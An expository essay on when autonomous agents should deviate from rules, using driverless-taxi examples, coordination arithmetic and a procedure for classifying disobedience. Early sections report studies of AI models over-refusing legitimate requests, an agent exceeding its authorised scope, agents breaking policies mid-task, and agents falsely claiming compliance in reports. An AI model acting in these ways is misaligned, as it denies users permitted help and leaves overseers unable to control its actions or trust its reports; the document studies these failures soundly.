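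The last column matters most for deviation, because an agent needs judgement in situations that nobody trained it for. A model trained on the flour situation also became more like people in its decisions about loans and late essays. To check whether the models had just become more lenient everywhere, DiSorbo and colleagues shuffled the six versions of each situation and compared the models' refusal rates with people's. The true order fitted best, so the models had learned something about which exceptions people grant. But the same researchers wrote all ten situations in the same format, so going from one to another is a much smaller change than moving from a shop to a road.

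A model can also match people's refusal rates without matching their judgement. If 60 per cent of people would accept an order from 10.01 miles away, a model can match that rate by accepting 60 per cent of such orders at random. Language models normally include some randomness in their answers. When DiSorbo and colleagues set it to zero, the fine-tuned models generally either always refused a given version or never did, so the intermediate rates came largely from chance. A split among people can reflect real disagreement, but a customer whose order is accepted or refused at random has reason to complain.

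### Too rigid in conversation, too loose at work

Newer models can also be rigid when a user wants help breaking somebody else's rule. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested 18 model configurations on 1,290 invented requests. Most requests involved a rule that was unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, was applied unfairly, or was sound but allowed a justified exception. A control group of requests involved good rules. The models refused 75 per cent of the requests about rules that did not deserve compliance, even when helping posed no separate danger.

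The models sometimes refused even when they recognised the problem with the rule. They engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5 per cent of cases. If this figure and the refusal rate cover the same responses, at least 32 per cent of the responses discussed the reason and still refused. An agent can thus recognise a reason for an exception without letting it influence its decision.

Two features of the study limit what it shows about deviation. Only the last group of bad cases, in which a valid rule meets a compelling reason, resembles the taxi's case. In the others, the rule is flawed or misapplied. The models also had to decide whether to help a stranger whose story they could not check. Pattison and colleagues removed cases in which the facts were unclear or a reasonable person might defend the rule, but a real user can invent a clear story. Some caution is reasonable if a false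 story would lead the model to do harm.

The opposite failure appears when models carry out tasks. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October release after internal tests in which it tended to exceed its authorised scope without checking back. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI's head of safety systems finds it difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

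*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) measures this failure with MAC-Bench, a test that turns regulations into checkable rules and examines every step an agent takes with its tools. GPT-5 completed 98.2 per cent of its tasks but had a compliance rate of 35.2 per cent. For GPT-4o, the figures were 96.8 and 38.5 per cent. In the earlier study, GPT-4o would not spend an extra cent on flour. The two studies used different rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but the model refuses when a question puts the policy next to the proposed exception and often breaks the rule when it has a task to finish and the rule is one consideration among many.

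Most of these breaches are probably not deviations in the strict sense, because nothing shows that the agent weighed the rule and decided against it. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) gives a better idea of how agents break rules. It tests 30 model configurations on work governed by long policy documents, which sometimes forbid what the immediate request invites. Some agents obeyed a request they came across during the work, although the policy gave it lower priority. Others ran a required check and ignored the result, or got the details of a rule wrong as the task went on. Ignoring a failed check comes closer to deviation than misremembering a rule, which is an accidental violation.

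Some agents also claimed in their final reports that they had complied, whether or not they had. If a taxi writes "speed limit observed" after every trip, the authorities can't tell from its reports whether it sped. This is another reason to have a component outside the taxi's control produce the reports.

### From a written case to an action

A written case states the rule and the unusual fact, so the person or model judging it only has to decide whether that fact justifies an exception. The driver at the red light knows that someone has fainted and that no other car is near, but a driverless taxi would have to notice the person, distinguish fainting from sitting down to rest, and check the junction. In terms of the threshold for deviating, the written case sets the probability that the reason is real to 1 and tests only whether the reason is good enough. A model that agreed with people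 on every written case could still break a speed limit because it mistook a passenger's cough for an emergency.

People's answers are an imperfect standard too. The participants in DiSorbo and colleagues' study spent about a minute on each situation, including their explanation, and their answers had no consequences. They might be less ready to drive through a real red light. Even if they would do as they said, a majority can be wrong, particularly about harm to people the case does not mention. Agreement with them shows that a model can recognise which exceptions a certain group accepts when someone states the facts. To deviate from norms well, an agent needs that ability, but it also has to find the facts and act on its judgement.

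A single score can hide which mistakes an agent makes. Suppose two taxis each make 100 trips, 10 of which are emergencies that justify speeding. One taxi never speeds. The other speeds in all 10 emergencies and on 10 ordinary trips. Both make the right choice on 90 trips, but the first fails its sick passengers and the second needlessly endangers pedestrians. For a similar reason, Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, propose measuring compliance with a given rulebook as a profile. They report separately how far a system meets its obligations, how well this survives pressure and rewording, and whether the system tends to refuse too much. Because the profile measures compliance with the rulebook, a justified breach would presumably count against the agent unless the rulebook contained the exception.

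A test of deviation would need pairs of tasks that look alike at the start. For example, the taxi's passenger is having a heart attack in one task, while in the other she has indigestion and wants to catch a train. The taxi would have to find out which task it faced by asking her questions or calling a doctor, and the testers would score what it then did on the road.

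## What deviation costs in predictable coordination

Even a taxi that judged every exception correctly would make trouble for other road users, because they cannot see its reasons. A driver approaching a junction on the main road knows the traffic code. She does not know that the taxi on the side road has a sick passenger, or that it has decided to pull out in front of her. Norms allow agents to plan around one another without asking, and a departure that nobody could foresee makes this less safe. The argument against deviation on these grounds runs as follows:

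1. A norm helps agents to coordinate because each of them can plan on the others keeping it.
2. They can plan on this only if departures are rare or if they can foresee them.
3. When an agent departs on private grounds, which others cannot observe, its departures are neither rare nor foreseeable.
4. So an agent that departs on private grounds takes away the norm's benefit, even if its reasons are good.

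This argument leaves room for departures that others can foresee, unlike social laws in their strict form, which leave room for none.

The first premise is truer of some norms than of others. Driving on the left does little besides coordinate traffic. A speed limit also protects people who do not plan on it, because a slower car does less damage to anyone it hits. A taxi that speeds past a child who has never heard of the limit may put the child at risk without violating anyone's expectations. The coordination argument therefore covers only part of the harm a deviation can do, the part labelled *L* in the threshold formula.

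### Expectations and how they fail

In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Bicchieri (2014) argues that norms exist only as long as people collectively believe in them. She separates conventions from social norms by people's reasons for conforming. People follow a convention, such as using a sign language or driving on one side of the road, because they expect most others to follow it and want to coordinate with them, so conforming is in their immediate interest. With a social norm, such as paying one's share, a person would gain by breaking the rule while others keep it, so people back these norms with sanctions.

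Giving way at a junction has features of both. A driver on the side road would rather not wait, but she has good reason to stop as long as she believes that drivers on the main road will keep going. If they start to slow down, she can use the gaps, which gives them more reason to slow. Bicchieri illustrates this kind of self-fulfilling expectation with a stock market in which everyone believes that prices will crash within a month, so everyone sells at once and prices fall.

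An expectation combines a belief with a goal, according to Castelfranchi, whose account Slavkovik and colleagues summarise. The agent believes that something will be the case and wants to know whether it is. A driver who expects the taxi to yield therefore watches what it does and learns from the result. If the taxi does not yield and she cannot see the sick passenger, she wrongly learns that it ignores priority, and she will trust the next taxi less.

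A visible departure can also give other people an excuse to deviate. Bicchieri considers "nobody else pays" a reasonable justification for not paying one's dues under a social norm, but not for breaking a moral norm, which people are supposed to keep whatever others do. Drivers who see taxis pulling out may conclude that the priority rule has lapsed and start pulling out themselves, even when they have no emergency.

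Norms can survive a good deal of deviation, however. Bicchieri calls a norm stable if a large part of the population durably obeys it, and she allows that some transgressions don't threaten it. People mostly treat norms as default rules, which they follow without thinking until conforming has clearly become too burdensome. She notes that players in repeated social dilemmas cooperate at first, and that cooperation then drops steeply. If drivers rely on priority just as unthinkingly, early deviations will have little visible effect on how they drive, so a city that waits for driving habits to change before it acts may act too late.

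### A car with priority at a junction

A constructed example shows how a small share of deviations can make relying on a norm worse than taking precautions. A car on the main road has priority over a car on a side road. The main-road car can slow down as a precaution, which always prevents a collision but means a loss of 2 from the delay. Or it can rely on the norm and keep going, which loses nothing if the other car yields and 40 if it does not. If the other car fails to yield without warning in a share *u* of crossings, relying on the norm loses 40*u* on average. Slowing down is better once 40*u* exceeds 2, or when *u* is above 5 per cent.

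| Unannounced deviations per 100 crossings | Loss if the car relies on the norm | Loss if it always slows | Benefit left from the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 40 | 200 | 160 |
| 4 | 160 | 200 | 40 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 8 | 320 | 200 | 0 |

When the other car fails to yield at 8 of every 100 crossings, the car with priority slows at all 100 and loses 200. It loses 184 of that at the 92 crossings where the other car yields. Its driver gains nothing when the other drivers yield, because she cannot know beforehand that they will.

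Now suppose that half of the 8 deviating cars announce their deviation, for instance with a warning signal. The car with priority slows for those 4, losing 8, and relies on the norm at the other 96 crossings, losing 160. Its total loss of 168 is still below the 200 it would lose by slowing at every crossing, so it continues to rely on the norm. (The relevant deviation rate is now 4 out of the 96 crossings without a warning, or 4.2 per cent.) But the car keeps only 32 of the 200 that full compliance would have saved it, so people can still rely on a norm after most of its benefit has gone.

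The driver also has to find out what the share is. If it is 4 per cent, the number of deviations in 100 crossings will often be as low as 2 or as high as 6. She could easily conclude that relying on the norm is much safer than it is, or that it is no longer worthwhile. Drivers therefore need to know that deviations are rare, and one with little experience of taxis may sensibly slow for them even when their record is good.

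Whether private grounds push the share above 5 per cent depends on which grounds the agent accepts. Suppose 1 trip in 200 involves a real emergency and the taxi fails to yield only on those trips. If all cars on side roads did the same, the share would be 0.5 per cent and the car with priority would lose 0.2 per crossing, a tenth of the norm's benefit. That is a modest loss for saving lives. The third premise is therefore too strong, since departures on private grounds can still be rare.

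The premise is more plausible when we allow for mistakes. If only 30 of every 100 reported emergencies are real and the taxi believes every report, the share rises to about 1.7 per cent and the other driver loses a third of the benefit. If the taxi also accepts lateness as a reason, the share could be any size.

Software adds a further risk, because many cars may run the same program. If one company's taxis make up a fifth of the traffic from side roads, and an update leads them to pull out in 30 per cent of their crossings, they alone bring the share to 6 per cent, and it no longer matters how carefully everyone else drives. Boella and colleagues report work by Davidsson and Johansson, who conclude that the more open a society of agents is, the more it has to depend on the agents' owners and designers for norm-governed behaviour. A city's roads are about as open as such a society gets. The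 taxi company can notice that its deviations are adding up much more easily than any one taxi can, and each taxi's calculation should include the fleet's rate as well as its own.

### What a deviating agent owes to those who rely on it

Drivers tend to feel they have a right to rely on one another. Bicchieri thinks this feeling rests only on habit, because people come to believe that what usually happens ought to happen. Slavkovik and colleagues also hold that expectations do not presuppose rights. Andrighetto, Tummolini and colleagues argue in *A convention or (tacit) agreement betwixt us* that the right is real. They think a convention creates a tacit agreement, and someone who breaks it may wrong the people who counted on it.

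Their argument starts with an example in which Alice needs to borrow Bob's car. She overhears him accepting a lift for tomorrow and concludes that his car will be free. Bob, who knows that she needs it, tells her that she heard correctly, so she decides not to book a taxi. If Bob takes the car after all, her loss is the alternative she gave up. He therefore has to warn her if he changes his mind or, if it is too late for a warning, leave her the car or compensate her. But if Alice books a taxi anyway, to be safe, she has not relied on Bob, and he does not owe her even a warning.

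The principle is harder to apply to strangers at a junction, because the taxi on the side road has told the other driver nothing. Andrighetto, Tummolini and colleagues answer that in some contexts everyone takes silence to confirm what the others expect, provided they share a value of not being hostile to one another. A driver who says nothing about her plan to pull out lets the other driver count on her to stop. It is doubtful that software can share such a value, but the taxi's operator can, and the operator also decides what the taxi announces.

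An operator might try to escape the duty by publishing a statement that its taxis sometimes fail to yield. But few drivers would read it, and those who did would have to slow for every taxi they met, so the operator would only have shifted the burden to them.

A designer can find the duty useful without settling whether the right is real, because a warning reduces the other driver's loss from 40 to 2. Compensation can also protect reliance when the loss is a dented door or lost time, though not when it is a death. If the deviating party always repaid the full 40, the driver with priority could rely on the norm however often others broke it. If she could expect to recover only 32 of the 40, she would risk losing 8 at each deviation, and the share of deviations at which slowing becomes worthwhile would rise from 5 to 25 per cent.

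Compensation also requires someone to claim it from. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, distinguish useful laws, which eliminate undesirable outcomes if agents follow them, from gap-free laws, which ensure that some agent is responsible for such an outcome. They look for the law of each kind with the fewest restrictions. The driver at the junction cannot be sure that other agents will follow a useful law. A gap-free law would not help her predict what the taxi will do, but it would establish who should pay compensation.

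### Laws that loosen when no plan fits

Some designs build flexibility into the law so that an agent in difficulty does not have to break it. In *Flexible Social Laws*, Briggs and Cook (1995) write that social laws spare agents from exchanging messages and shorten their planning, but can be so restrictive that they limit soundness. They appear to mean that an agent may find no lawful plan for a problem it could otherwise solve. They claim that flexible laws keep most of the benefits without this limit and can make planning exponentially more efficient. They acknowledge that the benefits disappear in the worst case and that the resulting plans may not be the best ones.

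An agent could plan under a sequence of laws, from strict to loose, moving to a looser one only when it finds no plan under the stricter one. Suppose a taxi first looks for a route under a strict law that keeps it on one-way streets, where it never has to exchange messages. This takes 1 second. If it finds no route, it searches for another 5 seconds under a looser law that also allows two-way streets. If that also fails, it negotiates with every vehicle nearby, which takes 60 seconds. Suppose that out of 100 trips, 90 succeed under the strict law, 8 under the looser one and 2 only by negotiation. Planning then takes 270 seconds in total, compared with 6,000 if the taxi negotiated every time.

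The taxi can solve any problem that negotiation can solve, because it can still negotiate if neither law yields a route. In the worst case it takes 66 seconds instead of 60, because it tries both laws before negotiating. It may also take a longer route than necessary, because it accepts a route under the strict law without checking whether the looser law would allow a shorter one.

This arrangement answers the coordination argument better than free judgement does. The taxi moves to a looser law because it has found no plan under the stricter one, and an inspector could verify this by running the planner again on the same data. The inspector could not rerun a judgement that speeding seemed worthwhile in the same way. The arrangement also makes the taxi communicate most when it is least constrained and other drivers most need to hear from it.

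This approach shares a weakness with the strict ordering of options. A tight deadline can rule out every lawful plan, even when the reason for the hurry is trivial. Designers would have to restrict the goals that justify moving to a looser law, for example to reaching the destination at all or reaching a hospital in time. Other drivers also need to know which law the taxi is following, because from the main road they can't tell a taxi that loosens its law without any notice from one that ignores it.

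Another possibility is to fit the law to the chance of a conflict. *Non-Deterministic Social Laws* objects that ordinary social laws apply to every pattern of behaviour, even where the probability of conflict is acceptably small. It defines laws for particular families of probability distributions over agents' behaviour, and tests them in traffic simulations. At the junction, suppose that a compulsory stop imposes a loss of 1 on each car on the side road, and prevents a loss of 40 whenever another car is coming. If another car is coming in 10 per cent of crossings by day, the stop prevents an average loss of 4, which is more than the loss it imposes. If the figure is 1 per cent at night, the stop prevents an average loss of only 0.4, which is less. A law that required the stop only by day would remove a reason to deviate at night, and everyone could tell from the clock when it applied. It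 would fail on the night of a football match, when the traffic no longer fits the assumed pattern.

Designers could also delete constraints from a law that has turned out to be too strict. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) prove that relaxing a given social law in this way is NP-hard, although they find a restricted setting in which designers can efficiently produce laws with as few constraints as possible. The difficulty is understandable, because one rule may be safe to remove only while another stays in place. A taxi that drops a rule because it looks pointless from where it is has not worked out which rules can safely be removed together.

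### Listed conditions, advance notice and strict norms

Even if the law stays fixed, an operator can limit and publish the conditions under which its taxis may deviate from it. The city has not accepted these conditions as exceptions and may still fine the taxi, but the list helps other drivers foresee deviations. If it contains only life-threatening emergencies, they can estimate how often a taxi will fail to yield but not when. If it contains a condition that everyone at the junction can see, such as floodwater rising around the cars on the side road, they also know when to expect this. They can then slow down when they see the flooding and rely on the norm at all other times, even if floods are common.

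Fitoussi and Tennenholtz consider simplicity, in addition to minimality, as a standard for choosing laws, and they connect it with the capabilities that agents need. A long list of conditions is harder to use because the taxi has to be able to detect each condition and other drivers have to remember it. Drivers at a junction won't recall every condition in a taxi company's long policy, so a short list of visible conditions probably helps coordination more than a complete one.

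When other agents cannot see the condition that justifies a deviation, the deviating agent has to warn them. Take the earlier figures (a gain of 20 if the emergency is real, harm of 8 if it is not, and an expected fine of 2), and suppose that a car with priority is approaching. Without a warning, the loss to reliance is 40, and the probability of a real emergency would have to exceed 50/28 to justify deviating. Since this threshold is above 1, the taxi should wait even if it is certain that its passenger is dying. With a warning that the other driver notices, the loss is 2 and the threshold falls to 12/28, or about 0.43, so the same emergency can justify deviating. An explanation after the fact cannot lower the threshold in this way because it comes too late to prevent a crash.

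The warning has to reach the people who rely on the norm while they can still act on it. Suppose that a quarter of the announcements in the junction example go unnoticed, because the other driver is deaf or has the radio on. One of the 4 announced deviations then has the same effect as an unannounced one. The car with priority loses a total of 200 at the 5 deviations that surprise its driver and 6 at the 3 that do not. That makes 206, more than the 200 it would lose by always slowing, so its driver may as well ignore the norm, even though half of the cars that broke it announced that they would.

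Agents can also abuse warnings. A taxi that can make others slow down by switching on a signal in effect has priority, so every taxi has an incentive to use the signal. If half of all crossings involved an announced deviation and none involved an unannounced one, the car with priority would lose 100 per 100 crossings. The signal would then remove half of the norm's benefit, even though no one was surprised. There must therefore be a limit on when an agent may give a warning. A published list of conditions can set that limit, and the agent can use the signal to tell other drivers that a listed condition they cannot see has occurred.

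A designer may prefer to forbid deviation from some norms altogether, most obviously those where a mistaken deviation would do grave harm. Suppose the harm from deviating wrongly is 1,000 instead of 8, while the gain remains 20, the expected fine 2 and the loss to reliance 1. The threshold becomes 1,003/1,020, or about 98 per cent. An agent will seldom be that sure, and its estimates are unlikely to be accurate enough to distinguish 97 per cent from 99. Forbidding deviation therefore sacrifices very little, and it lets other agents rely on the norm being followed.

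However, strictness suits norms where wrongly deviating is far worse than wrongly complying, not every norm where wrongly deviating could do great harm. If complying would also kill someone, so that the gain from deviating is 1,000 too, the threshold drops to about 50 per cent, and a strict norm would forbid many deviations that should happen. The robot guide dog is in this position because its user can be hit by a car whether it obeys or disobeys.

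Reliance is also harder to protect when the possible harm is severe. In the junction example, drivers are better off slowing once the share of cars that fail to yield exceeds the loss from slowing divided by the loss from a collision. If the loss from a collision were 400, that threshold would be 0.5 per cent. If 1 per cent of cars fail to yield because of bad brakes or an overlooked sign, drivers will slow whether or not the taxis are allowed to deviate. A strict norm would still prevent some collisions, but it would not restore drivers' confidence to drive through without looking.

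### When keeping the rule is the surprise

The coordination argument assumes that people expect agents to keep the rule. Often they expect a sensible exception, and an agent that complies then upsets their plans. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind a driverless car at a red light. The ambulance driver chose that lane because only one car was in it, and expects the car to edge over the stop line and out of the way, as most human drivers would. If the car is built never to cross a stop line on red, it stays where it is and the ambulance cannot get through.

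Slavkovik and colleagues hold that norms are necessary for coordination but should tolerate exceptions. The guide dog shows how both can be true. A user who expects the dog to refuse to cross when a car is coming plans around that refusal, and may step off the kerb with less hesitation. A dog that always obeyed would follow its stated norm but leave her exposed to traffic.

Suppose bystanders expect an exception on 6 of 100 occasions. An agent that never deviates surprises them 6 times, while an agent that makes those 6 exceptions and 1 that nobody expected surprises them once. Measured by the number of surprises, the second agent is more predictable, even though it breaks the rule 7 times.

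But the count depends on the bystanders agreeing, and often they do not. The participants in DiSorbo and colleagues' study mostly agreed about spending the extra cent on flour, so a friend could reasonably plan on it, but they were split over the pizza order from just outside the delivery area. Whatever the restaurant does with that order will surprise many people, but the customer can at least look up the 10-mile limit, if not how strictly the manager will apply it. When opinion is divided, the written rule is the better guide for planning because everyone has access to it.

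People also adjust their expectations. If every driverless car stays behind the line, ambulance drivers will learn within weeks to choose another lane. The cars are then predictable again, though patients may reach the hospital later than if the cars had moved. So the complaint that rigid agents are unpredictable applies mainly while people are new to them or cannot tell which cars are driverless. Once people know what to expect, objections to rigidity have to be about its results, such as delays for patients.

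People can learn an agent's exceptions in the same way if the agent makes them consistently and people can tell what prompted them. When a car edges over the line on red for an ambulance, every driver near the junction can hear the siren and learn when to expect this again. If the car does it for a passenger with chest pain, other drivers can't see the reason, so they learn only that such cars sometimes cross on red.

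## How others should respond to a deviation

Other drivers cannot see why a taxi crossed on red, but the city can ask its operator afterwards. Fining every violation would punish taxis that deviated to save a life, but cancelling the fine for anyone who offers an excuse would soon leave the rule with little effect. Slavkovik and colleagues want the response to depend on the kind of violation, and they design a procedure that an institution, meaning whoever monitors and enforces the norms, can use to tell the kinds apart.

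### Four types of disobedience

Slavkovik and colleagues call an intentional violation "disobedience". They distinguish its types by the argument the agent offers, whether it wants others to know about the violation, whether it accepts the sanction, and what it expects from the institution.

| Type | Example | Argument | Publicity | Sanction | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A house robot ignores its owner's request | None | Hides the act | Wants to avoid it | None |
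| Justified exception | A guide dog refuses to walk into traffic | A justification | Indifferent | Wants to avoid it | No obligation arose |
| Civil disobedience | An activist posts banned health images | An explanation of why the norm should change | Wants it seen | Accepts it | A new norm |
| Trolling | A car speeds to show off its owner's wealth | None | Wants it seen | Accepts it | A new sanction |

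An agent's type depends on how it presents its violation as well as on how good its reason is. For example, the house robot's owner has had two beers and asks for another. The robot's battery is low, so it goes to its charging station instead, and the owner may be too drunk to notice. This counts as direct disobedience because the robot's decision depends on the low chance that anyone will notice. But a low battery could be a good reason, and the same act might have been a justified exception if the robot had announced that it had to charge before it could fetch anything.

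The last column of the table is inconsistent because it mixes what agents expect with what the institution ought to do. For example, a man who speeds to show that he can afford the fines presumably does not expect the city to change them, but Slavkovik and colleagues think it should, because a fine he enjoys paying does not deter him.

### From a recorded event to a response

The procedure has six steps:

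1. The institution opens a case for every event it observes. The record covers the act, the circumstances, the evidence, the agent's account and any argument the agent offers.
2. It works out which obligations arose in those circumstances, after resolving conflicts between norms, and which of them the agent breached. If it finds no breach, it closes the case as obedience.
3. If information is missing or inconsistent, it tries to fill the gap, for instance by finding out whether the agent has a reason to offer. If this changes the circumstances on record, it repeats step 2.
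4. It checks the agent's argument against the account and the evidence. If the argument is a justification, passes the check and is one for which the enforcement policy permits a waiver, the institution waives or reduces the sanction and records an exception.
5. It classifies the remaining breaches. An accepted excuse makes a breach unintentional. For civil disobedience, the agent must have declared the act publicly, framed it as a protest, given an explanation that passes the check and shown that it will accept the sanction. For trolling, the agent must have declared the act publicly and offered no argument, and there must be signs, such as boasting, that it wants the sanction. Everything else is direct disobedience.
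6. It responds. Direct disobedience leads to a sanction and a review of the monitoring. Civil disobedience also leads to a sanction, but the institution passes the protest on to whoever reviews the norms. It sanctions trolls and keeps them out of the reform process, though what it learns about them can help it review the sanctions. It usually treats unintentional violations more mildly and looks for ways to inform agents better.

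The institution finds that the speed limit applied to the taxi with the sick passenger and that the taxi drove at 70. The operator submits a recording of the passenger's symptoms and the hospital's admission record. If the policy permits waivers for medical emergencies, the city cancels the fine, but the breach stays on file.

The breach stays on file because Slavkovik and colleagues separate the norms, which determine whether there was a breach, from the enforcement policy, which determines what happens next. If the city waives 200 speeding fines in a year, it can look up which companies received the waivers, on which roads and why. If it had exempted "emergencies" from the limit instead, the institution would have closed those 200 cases in step 2 without checking anyone's justification. The separation also lets the city be stricter or more lenient about fines without changing the limit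 that other drivers rely on.

### Did an obligation arise?

The table's "No obligation arose" fits poorly with a procedure that records a breach and then waives the sanction. The two are formally compatible, since an agent can be wrong about what the institution will find. But the table implies that the taxi breached no obligation, while the procedure implies that it did. The procedure's account is better for three reasons.

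If no obligation arose, the institution would find no breach in step 2 and close the case as obedience. It would never reach the waiver, so no case could count as a justified exception. The table's entry is also hard to reconcile with the definition of disobedience as intentional violation, because an agent that believes it had no obligation believes that it obeyed. Some duties also apply only after a breach. For example, a taxi that exceeds the limit ought to switch on its warning signal, but this duty would not apply if the taxi never had an obligation to drive at 50.

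The table should therefore list a waiver as what the agent expects. Elsewhere in the paper, Slavkovik and colleagues say that the agent expects no sanction, which is consistent with a waiver.

Legal theory offers some support for the other reading. *Doing What the Law Requires by Breaking Mandatory Laws* argues that principled disobedience does not necessarily violate people's legal obligations, and that those obligations may even require it. On this view, "waiver" is the wrong word for the result, because the agent could claim it as a right instead of receiving it as a favour. This objection is strong where the legal system ranks the duty to save a life above the speed limit, because the taxi would then have obeyed the law. Elsewhere, somebody has to judge whether the taxi's reason was good enough, and that happens only if the breach is recorded.

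### Cases in the wrong category

Direct disobedience covers every deviation that the other definitions do not, so it groups together cases that have little in common. Suppose the city permits waivers only for medical emergencies, and a taxi speeds to get its passenger away from an armed attacker. Its justification is true and passes the check, but the policy does not cover it. The institution then classifies the case as direct disobedience, along with those of taxis that sped to save time. Yet the city could learn from a case like the armed attack that its list of acceptable reasons is too short.

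The institution classifies a violation as direct if it gets no answer in step 3, so a malfunction can be classified that way too. A taxi with an outdated map, for example, may not know that it broke the speed limit and may have no excuse ready. Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022), in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, warn against confusing true disobedience with mere failure to conform, and this default invites that confusion.

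The publicity requirement excludes protesters who hide. In *Disruptive Disobedience*, Edyvane and Kulenovic think anonymous and covert disruption, such as "hacktivism", fits badly into a framework that expects dissenters to act openly and accept the legal consequences. The procedure would treat a covert protest as direct disobedience and would not report it to those who review the norm. Slavkovik and colleagues deliberately leave out whistleblowing, which can also be anonymous.

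Protesters who act openly face a different problem, because the procedure sanctions them by default. In *Expert Report for R. v. Breen*, Brownlee (2023) argues that climate activists' highly constrained and conscientious breaches, made as a last resort, have as good a claim to vindication as Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat. She also outlines a legal excuse for such activists based on the demands of deep conviction. If the institution accepted that excuse, the procedure would classify a deliberate protest as unintentional. If it instead granted a waiver because the protester offered a justification, it would record an exception, which is not sent to those who review the norm. Protesters therefore have to choose between escaping the sanction and having their complaint reviewed. If the protester is a software agent, the conviction would have to belong to the person behind it.

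A troll, by contrast, can get into the reform process with a slogan, because a slogan counts as an explanation and is hard to contradict with evidence. For example, the owner of the speeding car might announce that speed limits are an attack on freedom and that he will gladly pay the fine. He still pays it, so the damage is limited to the time reviewers waste on him.

The algorithm also assigns one type to each event, though an event can include several breaches. Suppose the taxi speeds to the hospital and then blocks a cycle lane while it waits for its next customer. The emergency justifies the speeding but not blocking the lane. The institution could open a separate case for each breach. It could also record the agent's argument, the result of the check and the sanction as separate entries, so that the record shows when an agent had a good reason but received no waiver.

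### Justifications that nobody can disprove

At its minimum level, the check in step 4 accepts any relevant claim unless something on record contradicts it. For example, a taxi that let its passenger out on a corner near the hospital can claim that she had chest pains. Nobody knows where she went, so nothing contradicts the claim.

A fine may no longer deter agents who can avoid it by falsely claiming an emergency. Suppose that arriving early is worth 5 to a taxi, that cameras catch half of all speeding and that the fine is 20. The expected fine of 10 deters the taxi from speeding. If the taxi can avoid the fine by claiming an emergency, and the city exposes only one false claim in five, the expected fine falls to 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2, which is less than the taxi gains by speeding. To deter it again, the city would have to expose more than half of all false claims, or charge more than 50 for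 each one it exposes. The earlier finding that a waiver lets the authorities raise fines without deterring honest agents therefore holds only if the authorities can tell which agents are honest.

The city could demand positive evidence instead, such as a recording from before the taxi sped up. This would catch more liars, but the city would also fine honest taxis whose microphones failed. A higher penalty for false claims is fairer if it applies only to agents that misreport what they observed. The taxi that mistook a panic attack for a heart attack reported its evidence truthfully and should not pay extra for its mistaken diagnosis.

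Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume an infallible institution. In practice, agents have a right to contest decisions, but appeals are left to future work. The procedure could already record the results of appeals, because it adds any change of category as a correction instead of overwriting the original. They also mention recent work on using language models to detect violations. Appeals would matter more if software did the reviewing, because models like those in DiSorbo and colleagues' study would reject many justifications that most people accept.

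They report no experiment either. They argue that they would have learned no more about their design's weaknesses from a toy system in a narrow domain than from conceptual analysis. That is doubtful, since they could have used even a toy system with some dishonest agents to measure how many false claims are accepted under different standards of evidence.

The procedure also starts only after the deviation, when it may be too late to prevent harm. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) adds pathways for overriding a machine's non-compliance, justifications for refusing a task, and careful tracking of security risks and transfers of liability. With an override, a traffic controller who knows that an ambulance is a minute away could order the taxi to slow down. If the passenger then died, the city would need to know who gave the order. But attackers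 could also target an override, and giving one to the guide dog's user would be dangerous because the user would be repeating the command that the dog had good reason to refuse.

### Explaining a deviation to those it affects

Most deviations never reach an institution. If someone's phone rings in a meeting, the others frown, or they learn that the caller was the person's sick father and excuse it. *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) simulates such reactions with 250 or 1,000 agents, each of which decides whether its owner's phone should ring. The agents move between homes, parties, meetings, a library and an emergency room. Some norms about answering depend on the place and others on the caller, so the norm to answer relatives can conflict with the norm to ignore calls in meetings.

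Some agents learn only from the sanctions they receive. Others also reveal who is calling and how urgent the call is. An agent's neighbours then sanction it only if they would have acted differently in its situation.

In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022), agents create their own norms in a similar setting. Each agent keeps a set of rules such as "if the call is urgent, ring". It learns how much reward each rule brings, combines or alters the most reliable ones to produce new rules, and drops weak ones. To explain a decision, an agent cites the norms that supported it. A neighbour considers only the cited norms that it also follows and the norms it thinks the agent broke. It weighs these by its own experience and withholds the sanction if it would have made the same choice.

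Both studies measured cohesion, which is how far those affected see the agents' actions as complying with norms, and social experience, which combines the payoffs of the phone's owner, the caller and the neighbours. Pragmatic agents give everyone's payoff equal weight, selfish agents favour their own, and considerate agents favour other people's. The 2018 results in the table come from a network of 250 agents after their learning had stabilised, and the 2022 results are averages from eight runs of 10,000 steps:

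| Study and society | Experience, sanctions only | Experience, with explanations | Cohesion, sanctions only | Cohesion, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, pragmatic | 1.11 | 2.14 | 61.2% | 82.0% |
| 2018, selfish | 1.22 | 2.13 | 63.5% | 82.0% |
| 2018, considerate | −0.33 | −0.14 | 41.3% | 48.4% |
| 2022, pragmatic | 1.21 | 1.94 | 55.6% | 88.8% |
| 2022, selfish | 1.10 | 1.55 | 49.2% | 68.5% |
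| 2022, considerate | 0.97 | 1.93 | 69.7% | 77.5% |

Explanations improved both measures in every society. In the 2018 study, considerate agents still did badly because they gave so much weight to their neighbours that they ignored calls they should have answered.

Some of the gain in experience comes from the scoring. When a phone rings in a library, a neighbour loses 1 if she gets no explanation and gains 1 if she gets one she accepts. Understanding why the phone rang may make her less annoyed, but she probably wouldn't enjoy the ring as much as silence. The figures for cohesion are easier to interpret, because they measure whether others accept the action.

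Acceptance can come from shared habits as well as from good reasons. In the selfish society of Agrawal and colleagues, the same norms emerged with and without explanations, but cohesion was 19 percentage points higher with them. The neighbours were selfish too, so they accepted selfish decisions they would have made themselves. Taxi drivers might be just as forgiving of one another's speeding, so they should not be the only ones to judge it.

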